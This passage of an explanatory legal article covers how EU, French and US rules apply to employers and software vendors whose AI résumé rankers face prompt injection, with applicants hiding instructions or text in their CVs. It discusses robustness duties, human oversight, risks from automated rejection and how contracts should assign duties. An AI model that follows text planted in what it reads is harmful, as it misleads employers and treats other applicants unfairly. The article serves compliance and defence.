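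The duties for these systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It moved the starting date for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, older systems generally came under these duties only once their design changed significantly.

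Two of the duties bear directly on prompt injection. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output. It also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which seems broad enough to include hidden skills as well as hidden commands. It sets no maximum attack success rate, so an operator will have to justify the level it achieves.

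Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to disregard or override its output, and they should be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer would struggle to show compliance if its recruiter approved 500 rankings in an afternoon.

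### Limits on automated decisions

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so employers can't wait until December 2027 to deal with data protection. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. Explicit consent is one exception, but even when a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

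Automatically rejecting every flagged applicant is therefore risky in the EU. Having a person approve each rejection without reviewing it doesn't solve the problem, because regulators expect real human involvement. The score itself can also count as an automated decision if the business receiving it relies heavily on it, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A résumé score that determines who gets an interview looks similar.

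France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, requires employers to formally assess the privacy risks before they use a selection algorithm in recruitment, according to Vigo Avocats (2022). Employers must also tell candidates about automated decisions, such as sorting applications by algorithm, according to L'Hôtellerie Restauration. The CNIL's *Guide recrutement* has separate chapters on ranking software and on lists of excluded candidates, so a French employer should consult both before keeping a list of people who hid text in their applications.

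The CNIL doesn't appear to have published a position on hidden text in résumés. A summary of Loupia (2026), in *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV*, mentions that the regulator is monitoring the practice, but that gives employers no rule to follow.

### American state and city rules

The main American rules written for hiring software come from states and cities, and they mostly concern discrimination and notice. New York City's law, which it began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers using covered automated tools to have an independent bias audit from the past year and to notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination rules to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Illinois began prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in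 employment and requiring notice in January 2026.

The date a law takes effect can change. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, so an employer has to check which version applies on the day it screens an applicant.

These three sets of rules can affect how an employer responds to prompt injection, although none was written to stop it. If a detector wrongly flags résumés with names in another alphabet more often than others, and the employer rejects every flagged applicant, the defence may discriminate against those applicants. The employer should compare flags and rejections across groups, because an audit of the ranking tool alone could miss such discrimination.

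The software company may be liable too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which sells recruiting software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### Who does what, and what the contract should settle

In the AI Act, the "provider" of a hiring system is normally the operator that builds the feature, and the "deployer" is the employer. The company that trained the language model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

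| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Give the operator documentation about the model | Notice before the model changes |
| Operator | Build in robustness, logging and human oversight (from December 2027) | Which attacks it tests, how often, and who sees the results |
| Employer | Assign trained reviewers, keep logs and inform applicants (from December 2027) | Access to the evidence behind each flag |

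An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may turn it into a high-risk system and unintentionally become its provider, taking on a provider's duties in addition to its own.

Mintz recommends asking vendors how they deal with text inside images, how they handle applicants' data and what bias tests they run. In Mintz's podcast *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, the employment lawyer Kevin Kim also suggests involving IT and security staff alongside HR and legal. IT and security staff are more likely to notice, for example, that a contract promises "prompt injection protection" without mentioning hidden skills.

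An employer and its software vendor can agree by contract which of them pays for a mistake, but they can't remove the applicant's rights. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, and an employer that blames its software for a rejection may also be held responsible.

The contract also needs to name whoever answers the applicant. The employer made the decision, but the operator may hold the original file, the extracted text and the list of known templates. If neither has agreed to bring these together within a few days, the applicant for the ward administrator's job can have a good explanation for the white line in the footer and still miss out on the job while the two companies work out who is responsible.
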